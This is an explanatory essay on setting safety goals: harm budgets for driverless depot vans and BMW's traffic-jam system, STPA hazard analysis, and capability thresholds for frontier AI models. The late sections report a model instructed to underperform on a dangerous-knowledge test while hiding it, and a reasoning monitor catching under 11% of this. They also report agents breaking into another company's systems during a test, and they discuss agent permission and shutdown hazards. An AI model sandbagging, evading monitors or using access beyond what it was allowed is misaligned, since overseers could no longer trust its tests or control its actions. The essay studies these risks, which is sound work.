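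The engineers did all this without estimating how often vans meet people. They will need that estimate later to show that the finished system stays within its limits, but by then they will know how the vans drive and can measure the frequency. The injury percentages are harder to estimate independently of the design. A van that usually brakes to 2 km/h before impact hurts fewer people than one that usually hits them at 9 km/h, even though both collisions are the same type. If the engineers change the braking, they may have to revise the 30%.

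The unit also matters, because a frequency per hour limits the risk from each van but not the total harm from a growing fleet. A depot with 50 vans, each running 2,000 hours a year, accumulates 100,000 hours a year, so its budget permits one moderate injury in ten years. A company with 100 such depots could have ten a year and still meet the norm.

### From hazard scenario to requirement at BMW

BMW used a budget of harm to develop its traffic-jam system, the company's first that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. Regulators have approved the system for speeds up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues describe the method with figures chosen more for clarity than for realism, so the numbers below don't show how safe the real car is.

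The team first defined the product, including where it operates, when it must hand control back to the driver, and its acceptance criterion. BMW's criterion is a positive risk balance, which means that switching the system on must reduce risk on average. In the example, human drivers have 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of comparable driving, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system's rate, multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1, must be lower than this. With a factor of 2, for instance, the limit would be 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is one severe injury or death in about 13 million hours.

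The system must pass this test separately for injuries of any severity, for severe injuries or worse, and for deaths, so preventing minor injuries can't offset extra deaths. The count leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

Next, the team listed hazard scenarios and what the car might do wrong in each. At this stage they described only the features of a scenario that affect the consequences. Rain, for example, makes a late reaction more likely but, in their analysis, does not change its consequences, so they left it for later. This keeps the list manageable, though Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees the list is complete.

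For a brief event, such as another car cutting in, they calculate the injury rate as

λ_injury = λ_scenario × p_behaviour × p_collision × p_injury

Here λ_scenario is how often the scenario occurs per hour, p_behaviour is the probability that the car does the wrong thing, p_collision is the probability that this leads to a collision, and p_injury is the probability that the collision causes an injury of the given severity. For a situation that lasts, such as following a lorry, the team multiplies the share of driving time spent in it by the rate of failures during that time, then by p_collision and p_injury.

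They can then accept the risk, change the product, or write a safety requirement. Werling and colleagues give an example of each.

A tree might fall between the car and the vehicle ahead. From a cautious estimate of one tree on German motorways every five years, the team calculates that this would happen to a given car about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. If the car never reacts and always hits the tree, and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, the rate of severe injury is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 0.4% of the human rate for severe injury or worse. The team accepts this risk and writes no requirement for it.

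In the example of automatic lane changes, they set a risk budget and solve the equation for the highest failure rate that would meet it. That rate is unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so they advise against offering the function. Restricting the conditions in which a function is offered usually reduces risk more than any other measure, but it can also make the criterion stricter. If human drivers have fewer accidents in the remaining conditions, the system needs a lower accident rate to do better than them.

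The car encounters a partly blocked lane once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour. If it doesn't react, it always hits the blocking vehicle, and one collision in ten is fatal, so never reacting would cause a death every 500 hours. The team allots this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate in the example. Solving for p_behaviour gives 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷. The requirement is therefore that the car fails to react at most once in two million encounters, a rate so low that the design needs redundant sensors.

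BMW's team graded this requirement ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four levels. But their calculated limit of one failure in two million encounters, at 0.02 encounters per hour, is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the most that SIL 4 permits in general industry. A team with only the grade could therefore badly underestimate how good its perception has to be. BMW's team used ASIL B to determine how rigorously to guard against software bugs and hardware faults, and the calculated figure to limit how often perception could miss the obstacle.

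These shares are provisional. If the car performs worse than expected in one scenario and better in another, the team can move some of the budget from the second to the first, as long as the total still meets the criterion.

BMW's method does not fully answer the complaint about exposure, because it takes scenario rates from data on customers' cars. This is reasonable in a traffic jam, where the car follows the vehicle ahead in a single lane and makes few decisions, so it will meet roughly the same situations as a human driver. The same data would be a poor guide for a robotaxi that chooses its own routes and speeds.

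### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

The calculations so far take the total budget as given. Warg and colleagues do not specify it, saying only that it must satisfy society and customers and be consistent with the state of the art.

Carmakers in Germany mostly use positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace this criterion to a German ethics commission, which held in 2017 that automated driving should be licensed only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Developers of general-purpose AI models make a similar comparison when they count only the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

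The result of the comparison depends heavily on which human drivers the system has to beat. Koopman and Widen imagine a new automated car, with modern safety equipment, on empty city streets in good weather. The average human driver has an older car and also drives on dangerous rural roads, in snow and at dusk, and the average includes drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest.

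Even a fair comparison between fleets can miss harm caused by the automation. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer fatal crashes than the human-driven fleet, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Each of these cars could still be more dangerous with the automation on than with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite Goodall (2023), which estimated that early users of a driving-automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than off.

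The depot would need its own baseline, since national road statistics show little about vans that move slowly around a yard. In its comments on draft rules for automated vehicles, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, warned that using decades-old national data to set the criteria for automated valet parking could make roads less safe. It asked for recent data from the same area and type of service, and for a criterion stricter than the current level of safety.

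How much better the system must be is also unsettled. Koopman and Widen note that a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves popularised the idea of deploying automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers. Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance could require a hundredfold improvement. A budget based on 10% less harm would be 90 times as large as one based on a hundredfold reduction, a much larger difference than most refinements to the engineering analysis could make.

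British law adds a duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025), a company must show it has taken every reasonably practicable measure, and may stop only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The company doesn't have to calculate the risk to show this.

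A budget can require less than ALARP when a cheap improvement is available. Suppose the depot's vans already meet their limits, and an inexpensive software change would halve the remaining injuries. The operator would have to make the change under ALARP, but could leave the vans as they are under a budget alone.

But a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and still be high if every way of reducing it further is very expensive. The nuclear regulator therefore also sets numerical limits that British nuclear plants normally have to meet, and operators use probabilistic analysis to show that their plants meet them. Using both tests seems better than using either alone, because the limits rule out unacceptable risks and ALARP requires operators to reduce risks below the limits where reasonably practicable.

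Road regulators have so far chosen a standard without a number. The new UN rules compare driverless vehicles with a "competent and careful human driver". An amendment to the accompanying guidance calls this a general concept, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Manufacturers must explain how they determine and apply it, and the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better than the others. At a UN session in March 2026, Japan's representative said the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a report on GlobalAutoRegs.

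Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), with draft principles for authorising vehicles. The department argues that a careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. But some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for a machine.

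The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has no large fleets yet, so trials would not produce enough data for a statistically significant result. Human accident rates differ between types of road, and some local police records are unreliable. Collision figures also come too late, because the government has to decide before a vehicle goes into service.

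Data from the United States partly support this caution. The consultation cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. A large fleet can evidently collect enough data on serious injuries, but deaths are much rarer. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one per 74 million miles, so human drivers would average less than one fatal accident over the distance in Waymo's study.

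The British draft has ten principles instead of a number. Most of them are about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department expects that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will make roads safer. This is plausible, but a trained model can drive that way for months and then fail to recognise something that no human driver would miss. The department acknowledges that automated vehicles may introduce different risks. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

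For now, a carmaker that wants to use a budget has to choose its own figure and convince the approval authority that it matches the safety of a careful and competent driver. Because the carmaker profits from the vehicle and also makes the first proposal on how many people the vehicle may injure, it is especially important for the authority to examine the choice of baseline and safety factor as closely as the engineering.

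### Whether a budget licenses deaths

Warg and colleagues expect many people to be disturbed when a company writes down how many deaths its product may cause. They reply that existing standards already accept some deaths, but less visibly, through integrity levels. For example, the hardware target for ASIL D is a failure rate greater than zero. Writing the number down lets other people see and object to it.

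Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, likewise argue that some incidents are inevitable when automated vehicles operate in open traffic, where designers cannot specify every situation in advance. They want developers to communicate the remaining risk from an early stage. A developer could guarantee no deaths only by keeping the vehicle off the road.

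These replies justify a limit above zero, but they do not show that every death within the limit is acceptable. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a vehicle that rolled through a stop sign. A human driver who did this would be negligent, and the manufacturer could presumably fix the fault. A budget that limits only total deaths would give the manufacturer no reason to do so.

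One remedy is to add rules of conduct, as in the British draft, which requires vehicles to obey traffic law. Warg and colleagues are sceptical of rules as safety goals, because a vehicle can keep to the speed limit and still hit people, and nobody can show that a list of rules is complete. Their argument counts against replacing the budget with rules, but not against using both. A depot could limit collisions to 0.2 per million hours and also forbid vans from entering a marked pedestrian crossing while someone is on it.

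### Who bears the remaining risk

A budget for the whole population can also hide a very uneven distribution of harm. Warg and colleagues point out that a manufacturer might find it harder to avoid children than adults, and could then allocate all the permitted deaths to collisions with children. This would meet the budget, and total deaths could be far below the human rate, but they doubt anyone would accept it. Koopman and Widen give a similar example, in which total deaths fall by half but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

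The same thing could happen in the depot. The budget allows its 50 vans to cause one moderate injury in ten years, or 0.1 per year. If 100 workers share this risk equally, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an injury each year. If the detector works well except in the spray and steam of the washing station, nearly all the risk falls on the five people who work there. Each of them then has about a 1 in 50 chance per year, even though the depot still meets its budget.

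An ethics report for the European Commission in 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more risk because of automated vehicles, even if total harm falls. The British draft is slightly weaker. It states that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which could permit a small increase for one group in exchange for a large benefit to others. The European report also suggested that vehicles adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities, such as those between people in cars and people on foot.

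A risk norm can include such protections. Engineers can make collisions with children a separate incident type with its own strict limit, or the depot's operator can limit the yearly risk to each worker as well as the total. The washing station would then exceed the per-worker limit, so the operator would have to slow the vans there or keep people out while the vans are moving.

Groups that the vehicle cannot or should not identify are harder to protect. For example, a car does not need to classify pedestrians by skin colour, so this distinction would make a poor incident type under Warg's conditions. But developers can label the people in their test data and compare how often the detector misses people in each group. If it misses one group more often, they can require better detection for that group without the car having to recognise who belongs to it.

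Every additional limit also needs evidence. If engineers divide pedestrian collisions into ten groups, each group has fewer incidents to count, so it takes longer to show that its limit holds. For small groups, the comparison of detection rates may be the only useful evidence before the vehicle goes into service.

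## Deriving constraints from the way a system is controlled

A budget of harm needs a frequency for every cause, but some causes don't have one. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, so that software could switch off the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was expected, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Nothing had broken, so failure rates for the sensors and the computer would not have revealed the danger.

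In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this loss and several others to argue that accidents often come from interactions between parts that all work as specified. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. People, software and organisations each control some process, and an accident happens when they fail to keep it within safe limits. On this view, a safety goal should be a constraint on how the system behaves, and a low failure rate for each part is not enough.

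Most of the older tools, including HAZOP and fault trees, are 50 to 70 years old. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that their assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete. One assumption is that a part behaves the same way alone as it does in the system. Another is that failures happen at random, so engineers can give them probabilities. Leveson and Thomas object that neither software nor people fail at random. Their method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats broken parts as one of many possible causes of accidents.

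### Inverting a hazard

Analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes the people involved consider unacceptable. For the depot, these could be a death or injury, a damaged van, and a missed delivery. The analysts then list hazards, which STPA defines more narrowly than ISO/IEC does. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that the designers can control and that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but wind blowing towards a city, which the designers cannot control, is not. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing at most seven to ten hazards and describing them without the word "unsafe", because the analysts have to specify what unsafe means.

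One hazard for the depot is that a moving van is closer to a person than its stopping distance. Inverting this gives the safety constraint that a moving van must stay more than its stopping distance away from every person. A second constraint applies if the first is violated. The system must then detect that the van is too close and prevent the collision or make it less severe.

Neither constraint includes radar or brakes. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution this early, because the team may overlook a better one. The hazard can also occur without a malfunction, whereas Pandey and colleagues derived all six of their depot goals from malfunctions.

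In *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, Berger (2024) notes that such a constraint can also be called a "safety goal". Berger concedes that constraints at this level can look like trivial restatements of the hazards. They become useful later, when analysts look for ways each controller could violate them.

### Who controls what in the depot

The next step is to draw the control structure. Controllers send commands, called control actions, to the process they control and receive feedback from it. Each controller also has a process model, which is its information about the current state of the process. For a person, this is what they believe is going on.

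A wrong process model can make a sensible action dangerous. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, the soft touchdown and a crosswind kept the switches in the landing gear from registering the aircraft's weight. The software therefore did not let the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual, so they increased engine power to stop sooner. This drove the aircraft forward into an embankment.

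The following example adds a dispatcher and a maintenance team to the depot prototype. The dispatcher works at the dashboard and decides which aisles are open to vans. The maintenance team services the building's sensors.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Closes and reopens aisles, stops vans | Dashboard showing van positions and one status for each aisle |
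| Maintenance team | Takes sensors out of service and returns them | Test readings and work orders |
| Central computer | Sends each van a path ten times a second | Building's sensors and van positions |
| Van's own controller | Brakes, steers and accelerates | On-board radar and camera, wheel speed |

The table already shows a weakness. The dispatcher decides when vans may return to an aisle, but the dashboard doesn't show who is still in the aisle. The maintenance team knows who is there but has no authority over the vans.

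### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

Analysts then ask when each control action could lead to a hazard. According to Leveson and Thomas, there are four possibilities, shown here for the dispatcher's action of closing an aisle to vans.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The dispatcher leaves the aisle open when a technician goes in |
| The controller takes it | The dispatcher closes the aisle during a change of shift, which diverts vans through a crowded loading area |
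| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The dispatcher closes the aisle after the technician has gone in |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The dispatcher ends the closure while a technician is still inside |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete", but analysts still have to think of the situation that makes an action unsafe, such as the change of shift.

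They also assume the worst case. An unsafe action stays on the list even if a safeguard might prevent the accident, because the safeguard might not work or be enough. Pandey and colleagues, by contrast, counted the vans' emergency braking as a reason for a lower grade.

Each unsafe action can be inverted into a constraint, just as a hazard can. The last row becomes the constraint that the dispatcher must not end a closure while anyone is still inside the aisle. Likewise, the maintenance team must not take a sensor out of service while fast vans can still enter the area it covers, and the central computer must not send a fast van through an area that no working sensor covers.

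### From a loss scenario to a requirement

Finally, analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. Suppose two technicians enter a closed aisle. One repairs a camera, while the other takes a lidar out of service to calibrate it and works behind a parked van, in a spot that only this lidar covers. The first technician finishes, marks the job as complete and leaves. Because the dashboard has one status for the whole aisle, it now shows "available". The dispatcher follows the procedure and reopens the aisle while the second technician is still in it.

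The central computer has not detected anyone there, so it sends a van through at 25 mph. The van's own sensors detect the second technician less than a second before impact, too late for the van to stop.

No part failed in this scenario. The dashboard displayed the latest message, the lidar was off because a technician had switched it off, and the computer planned a path around everyone it had detected. The most important constraint here is that an aisle stays closed to vans until everyone who entered it has confirmed that they have left. An engineer who listed the ways a lidar can break would probably not arrive at this constraint, and none of the depot's six published goals includes it.

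An experienced safety manager might have written this rule without any analysis. Factories have a similar rule for repairs, in which each worker puts a personal padlock on a machine's power switch. STPA is most useful where the team has no such experience, which is often the case with AI.

Analysts also consider correct actions that don't take effect. The dispatcher might close the aisle in time, but a van that has just lost its radio link could still drive in on its old path before the 3-second rule stops it.

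The two scenarios lead to requirements on particular parts of the system:

- The dashboard lists everyone inside a closed aisle, and the software refuses to reopen the aisle until the list is empty.
- The central computer treats any area without a working sensor as occupied, and keeps vans there below 10 mph so that they can stop within the range of their own sensors.
- Technicians may take a sensor out of service only in an aisle that is already closed.
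- Nobody enters a closed aisle until the computer confirms that all vans have left and that none can still drive in on an old path.

Berger works through a similar case, a 30-tonne driverless carrier on an industrial site. Its safety sensors detect people up to 4 metres away, but it needs about 15 metres to stop from full speed, so the site also relies on electronic tags that people wear. The loss scenarios include a person without a tag, a flat battery and a mix-up between a person's tag and a machine's. One resulting requirement is that the traffic control system must not cause a hazard when it has no information about who is nearby. This requirement resembles the depot's rule about areas without sensors.

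Some of Berger's other requirements are much weaker. One is to check the machine's control algorithm "for all possible scenarios", which nobody can do for a trained model. Berger explains that the case is imaginary and the team lacked technical experts. A team can use STPA to find where it needs a requirement, but it still has to know enough to write a good one.

The choice of boundary also affects which constraints are found. To keep a first analysis small, Berger suggests leaving out maintenance or analysing it separately. In the depot, leaving it out would have excluded both technicians, and the most important constraint would have been missed.

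### What PHASE changed for AI systems

Most guidance on STPA is for systems such as aircraft and power plants, where people largely agree on what counts as an accident. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether it also works for AI systems, whose harms are more disputed and whose workings are harder to inspect. They analysed three cases, following the handbook's steps:

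- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies before they suspect it
- a reinforcement-learning system, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human approving each dose
- text-to-image models that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

They found that the steps carried over with few changes, and wrote a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE) for people with no training in system safety.

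The largest change is in how analysts identify losses. In PHASE, they consult published lists of AI harms, regulations and the people affected. For the sepsis model, the losses include a baby's death, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and a breach of privacy. For the image models, they include a loss of creativity and diversity.

PHASE also extends the analysis to the people who build the model. Rismani and colleagues drew three control structures for each case, most of which covered a stage such as data collection, model development or everyday use. They found it hard to draw a useful boundary around the model itself, because developers choose its data and architecture but don't directly control what it learns.

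With this wider boundary, the analysis found that the team preparing data for the sepsis model might include a clinical variable that already reflects a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model could then score well in tests but give its warning only after the doctor had begun to suspect sepsis, when the warning would be of little use. Inverting this unsafe action gives the constraint that the data team must not use any variable that depends on such a suspicion. An analysis that looked for malfunctions in the finished model could easily miss this problem, because the model would be working as trained.

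The analysts also had to decide whether the doctor or the model was in control. A warning that doctors may ignore is feedback to them, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model is controlling the doctors and its mistakes become unsafe control actions. The same model can therefore need different constraints depending on the hospital's rules.

Another common finding was missing feedback between teams. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected, with no established way to report problems to that group.

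The evidence for PHASE is still limited. The lead author did the analyses, co-authors and outside experts checked them, and four graduate students tried a draft of the guideline. This supports the claim that the method can be applied to AI, but it doesn't show that PHASE makes systems safer. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes time and expertise, and that describing every relationship as control and feedback fits poorly when people make decisions together.

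### Constraints on an AI coding agent

AI developers now let coding agents write and change software inside their own companies. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to this use. They modelled a generic developer from public documents, so the constraints they derived don't describe any particular company's practice.

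They identified eight hazards and wrote three constraints for each, one more per hazard than in the depot example. The first constraint prevents the hazard, the second returns the system to safety if the hazard occurs, and the third covers recovery after a loss.

For example, one hazard is that the agent has more technical permissions than its task requires. The first constraint limits its permissions to the minimum for the current task. The second requires the system to detect any excess permissions and revoke them before the agent uses them. If the agent has already used them and caused a loss, the third requires the company to undo the changes, including cancelling any credentials and removing any accounts that came from the extra access.

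The third constraint is the most demanding, because a company can undo an agent's changes only if it has kept a record of them. Record-keeping affects the design from the start, and a team focused only on prevention could overlook it. The same applies to another hazard, in which other systems come to depend on the agent so heavily that nobody can safely shut it down.

Other constraints are harder to use as written. One requires safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities "at all times". It directly negates the hazard that safeguards do not match capabilities, but it doesn't specify how to measure those capabilities or which safeguards would be enough.

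### No priorities and no stopping point

STPA can produce hundreds or even thousands of unsafe actions and loss scenarios. Berger's main complaint is that they all appear equally important, although some clearly deserve more attention. The method also has no acceptance criterion, so a team can't use it to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can rank the losses, then rank each result by the losses it leads to. This would separate a missed delivery from an injury, but it doesn't help much in the depot, where most of the important results lead to the same loss, a death or injury.

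More fundamentally, they reply that the missing numbers would be unreliable anyway. *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix Results using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) criticises the matrix that many engineers use to combine severity and likelihood. Leveson argues that likelihood is the bigger problem because past data are a poor guide to new systems, which usually contain more software and are often built because the old ones were no longer good enough. The handbook gives an example from aviation, in which a manufacturer of lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

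Carlucci and colleagues left their results unranked for a similar reason. They argue that without data on how often things go wrong inside AI companies, estimates would seem more precise than they are. They leave the ranking to developers, who have such data.

As for when to stop the analysis, Leveson rejects the idea that it could ever show that a system is safe. *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, reports that Leveson ended a talk with a slide stating that hazard analysis can only help to find problems and "cannot prove that no problems exist".

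That is correct, but engineers still have to stop at some point, and a team with limited time has to choose which constraints to work on first. Without an explicit estimate of likelihood, it will probably rely on an unspoken one. BMW's team could dismiss the falling tree because they had calculated how little risk it added. In STPA, failing to brake for the tree would remain on the list of unsafe actions.

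Berger describes a scoring system that restores a way to prioritize. Analysts rate each unsafe action from 1 to 5 on severity, how little time there is to respond, and how poorly they understand the action, then multiply the three ratings. They drop low-scoring actions and look for loss scenarios only for the rest. They score each scenario by multiplying the action's score by two more ratings, one for the scenario's likelihood and one for how poorly they understand it.

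In the depot, reopening the aisle too soon might get 5 for severity, 5 for time and 2 for understanding, for a score of 50 out of 125. If the scenario with the two technicians gets 3 for likelihood and 2 for understanding, its score is 50 × 3 × 2 = 300 out of 3,125. If a team thought the scenario very unlikely, it would rate the likelihood 1, and the score would be 100.

Poor understanding usefully raises the score in this system, so analysts can't dismiss a danger just because they know little about it. But the system relies on the kind of likelihood estimate that Leveson distrusts. Berger also found that it shifted work to choosing ratings without reducing the total. And if the team drops an unsafe action too early, nobody will look for its causes.

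Some constraints don't need a number. For example, the depot's software can keep an aisle closed whenever someone is still inside, and this rule is easy to enforce. But no detector finds every person, so the engineers need to know how many misses they can allow. STPA doesn't give that number, but they could calculate it from the depot's budget of 0.2 faster collisions per million hours.

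## Safety thresholds for general-purpose AI models

Developers of large language models do not know where customers will use their models, which is a problem for all three methods described so far. To grade a hazardous event, a team needs a situation in which to rate severity, exposure and controllability. To use a budget of harm, the team needs a rate for each kind of incident, but some of the incidents that worry developers most have never happened. To apply STPA, the team needs a control structure. Analysts can draw one for a coding agent used inside its developer's own company, but not for every customer who might connect a model to other tools.

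*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that what these models can do depends on how people prompt them and which tools people connect to them. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Developers set capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, regardless of where customers use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

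The main argument for thresholds is that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, so developers can't wait for an accident to reveal the danger. Aviation and other high-risk industries learned much of what they know from accidents. AI developers can instead test what a model can do before anyone outside the company uses it.

### From threat model to threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a type of capability most closely if it meets five criteria:

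- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The possible harm is severe.
- People could not cause the same harm with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could undo it.

Three types of capability currently qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI describes how severe harm could occur and sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical".

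In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that limits attackers today, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI is concerned that a single person could then hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

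The two levels, High and Critical, are a little like integrity levels, but they grade the model's ability rather than a hazardous event. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. If a model reached that level first, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had decided on them.

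Developers then need tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 experts averaged 22% on this test. OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, roughly what the top fifth of experts achieve. Its GPT-6 Astra model scored 56%. For some harder tests, OpenAI chose the warning level through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. These warning levels rest on expert judgement, as did the severity ratings for the German road-works truck.

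### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, its then-unreleased model. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first time it had placed any model at that level.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated, because the model remembered old flaws from its training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

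OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on real software without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had broken into a copy of a widely used browser, but the experts then noticed that the copy lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

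The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's expert-led tests covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short, but it chose the stricter reading, which seems right when wrongly clearing a model could do far more damage than wrongly restricting it.

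The effects of the rating are hard to separate from those of an earlier incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after that incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the possible Critical rating then led the company to begin monitoring all use of Astra with tools and to keep many training and testing jobs on hold until they met stricter security rules. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

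When deciding whether to release Astra, OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. It looked at two possible causes, a malicious user and a model acting without authorisation. The safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, limiting who can use its most advanced cyber abilities, and monitoring that can stop the model's work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), compared with 59% for its predecessor.

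OpenAI's leadership decided that these safeguards were sufficient, and the company released Astra on 3 September. The rating had delayed parts of the work and made it more expensive, but had not stopped it completely. Smaller-scale training continued while OpenAI worked out the new requirements, and a large training run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI can reply that the halt was meant to last only until it had suitable standards. But it wrote those standards while a valuable model was held up until they were ready, when the pressure to find them sufficient was greatest.

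Tests of Astra also exposed a weakness in the argument for thresholds, which assumes that tests reveal what a model can do. OpenAI told the model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so on purpose. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate failures, compared with nearly 100% of its predecessor's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly. The result doesn't show that Astra tends to behave this way, since OpenAI had to instruct it to, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety if a model can fail on purpose without anyone noticing.

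### From expected harm to a shared threshold

Companies write their own thresholds, so the same test result can have different consequences. In 2026, two models became the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated its model High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so its model's higher success rate had no consequences under that policy.

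Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to derive a minimum that would apply to every company. Like the engineers who use a budget of harm, they start with the harm itself. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success.

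One analysis puts the harm from cybercrime without AI at $500 billion a year and divides it among ten types of attack, from phishing to attacks on a whole country's infrastructure. It then estimates how much harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add. For example, it estimates that criminals make 50,000 attempts a year to hold large companies' data to ransom, and that each success costs $4 million. It assumes that AI would add 10% more attempts and that 60% of these would succeed, as in a simulated attack. The added harm would then be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year. For all ten types together, the added harm would be $67.9 billion a year if the model were open to the public.

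The total depends heavily on who can use the model:

| Release condition | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify the model | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted users have access | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's staff use it | less than $0.01 billion |

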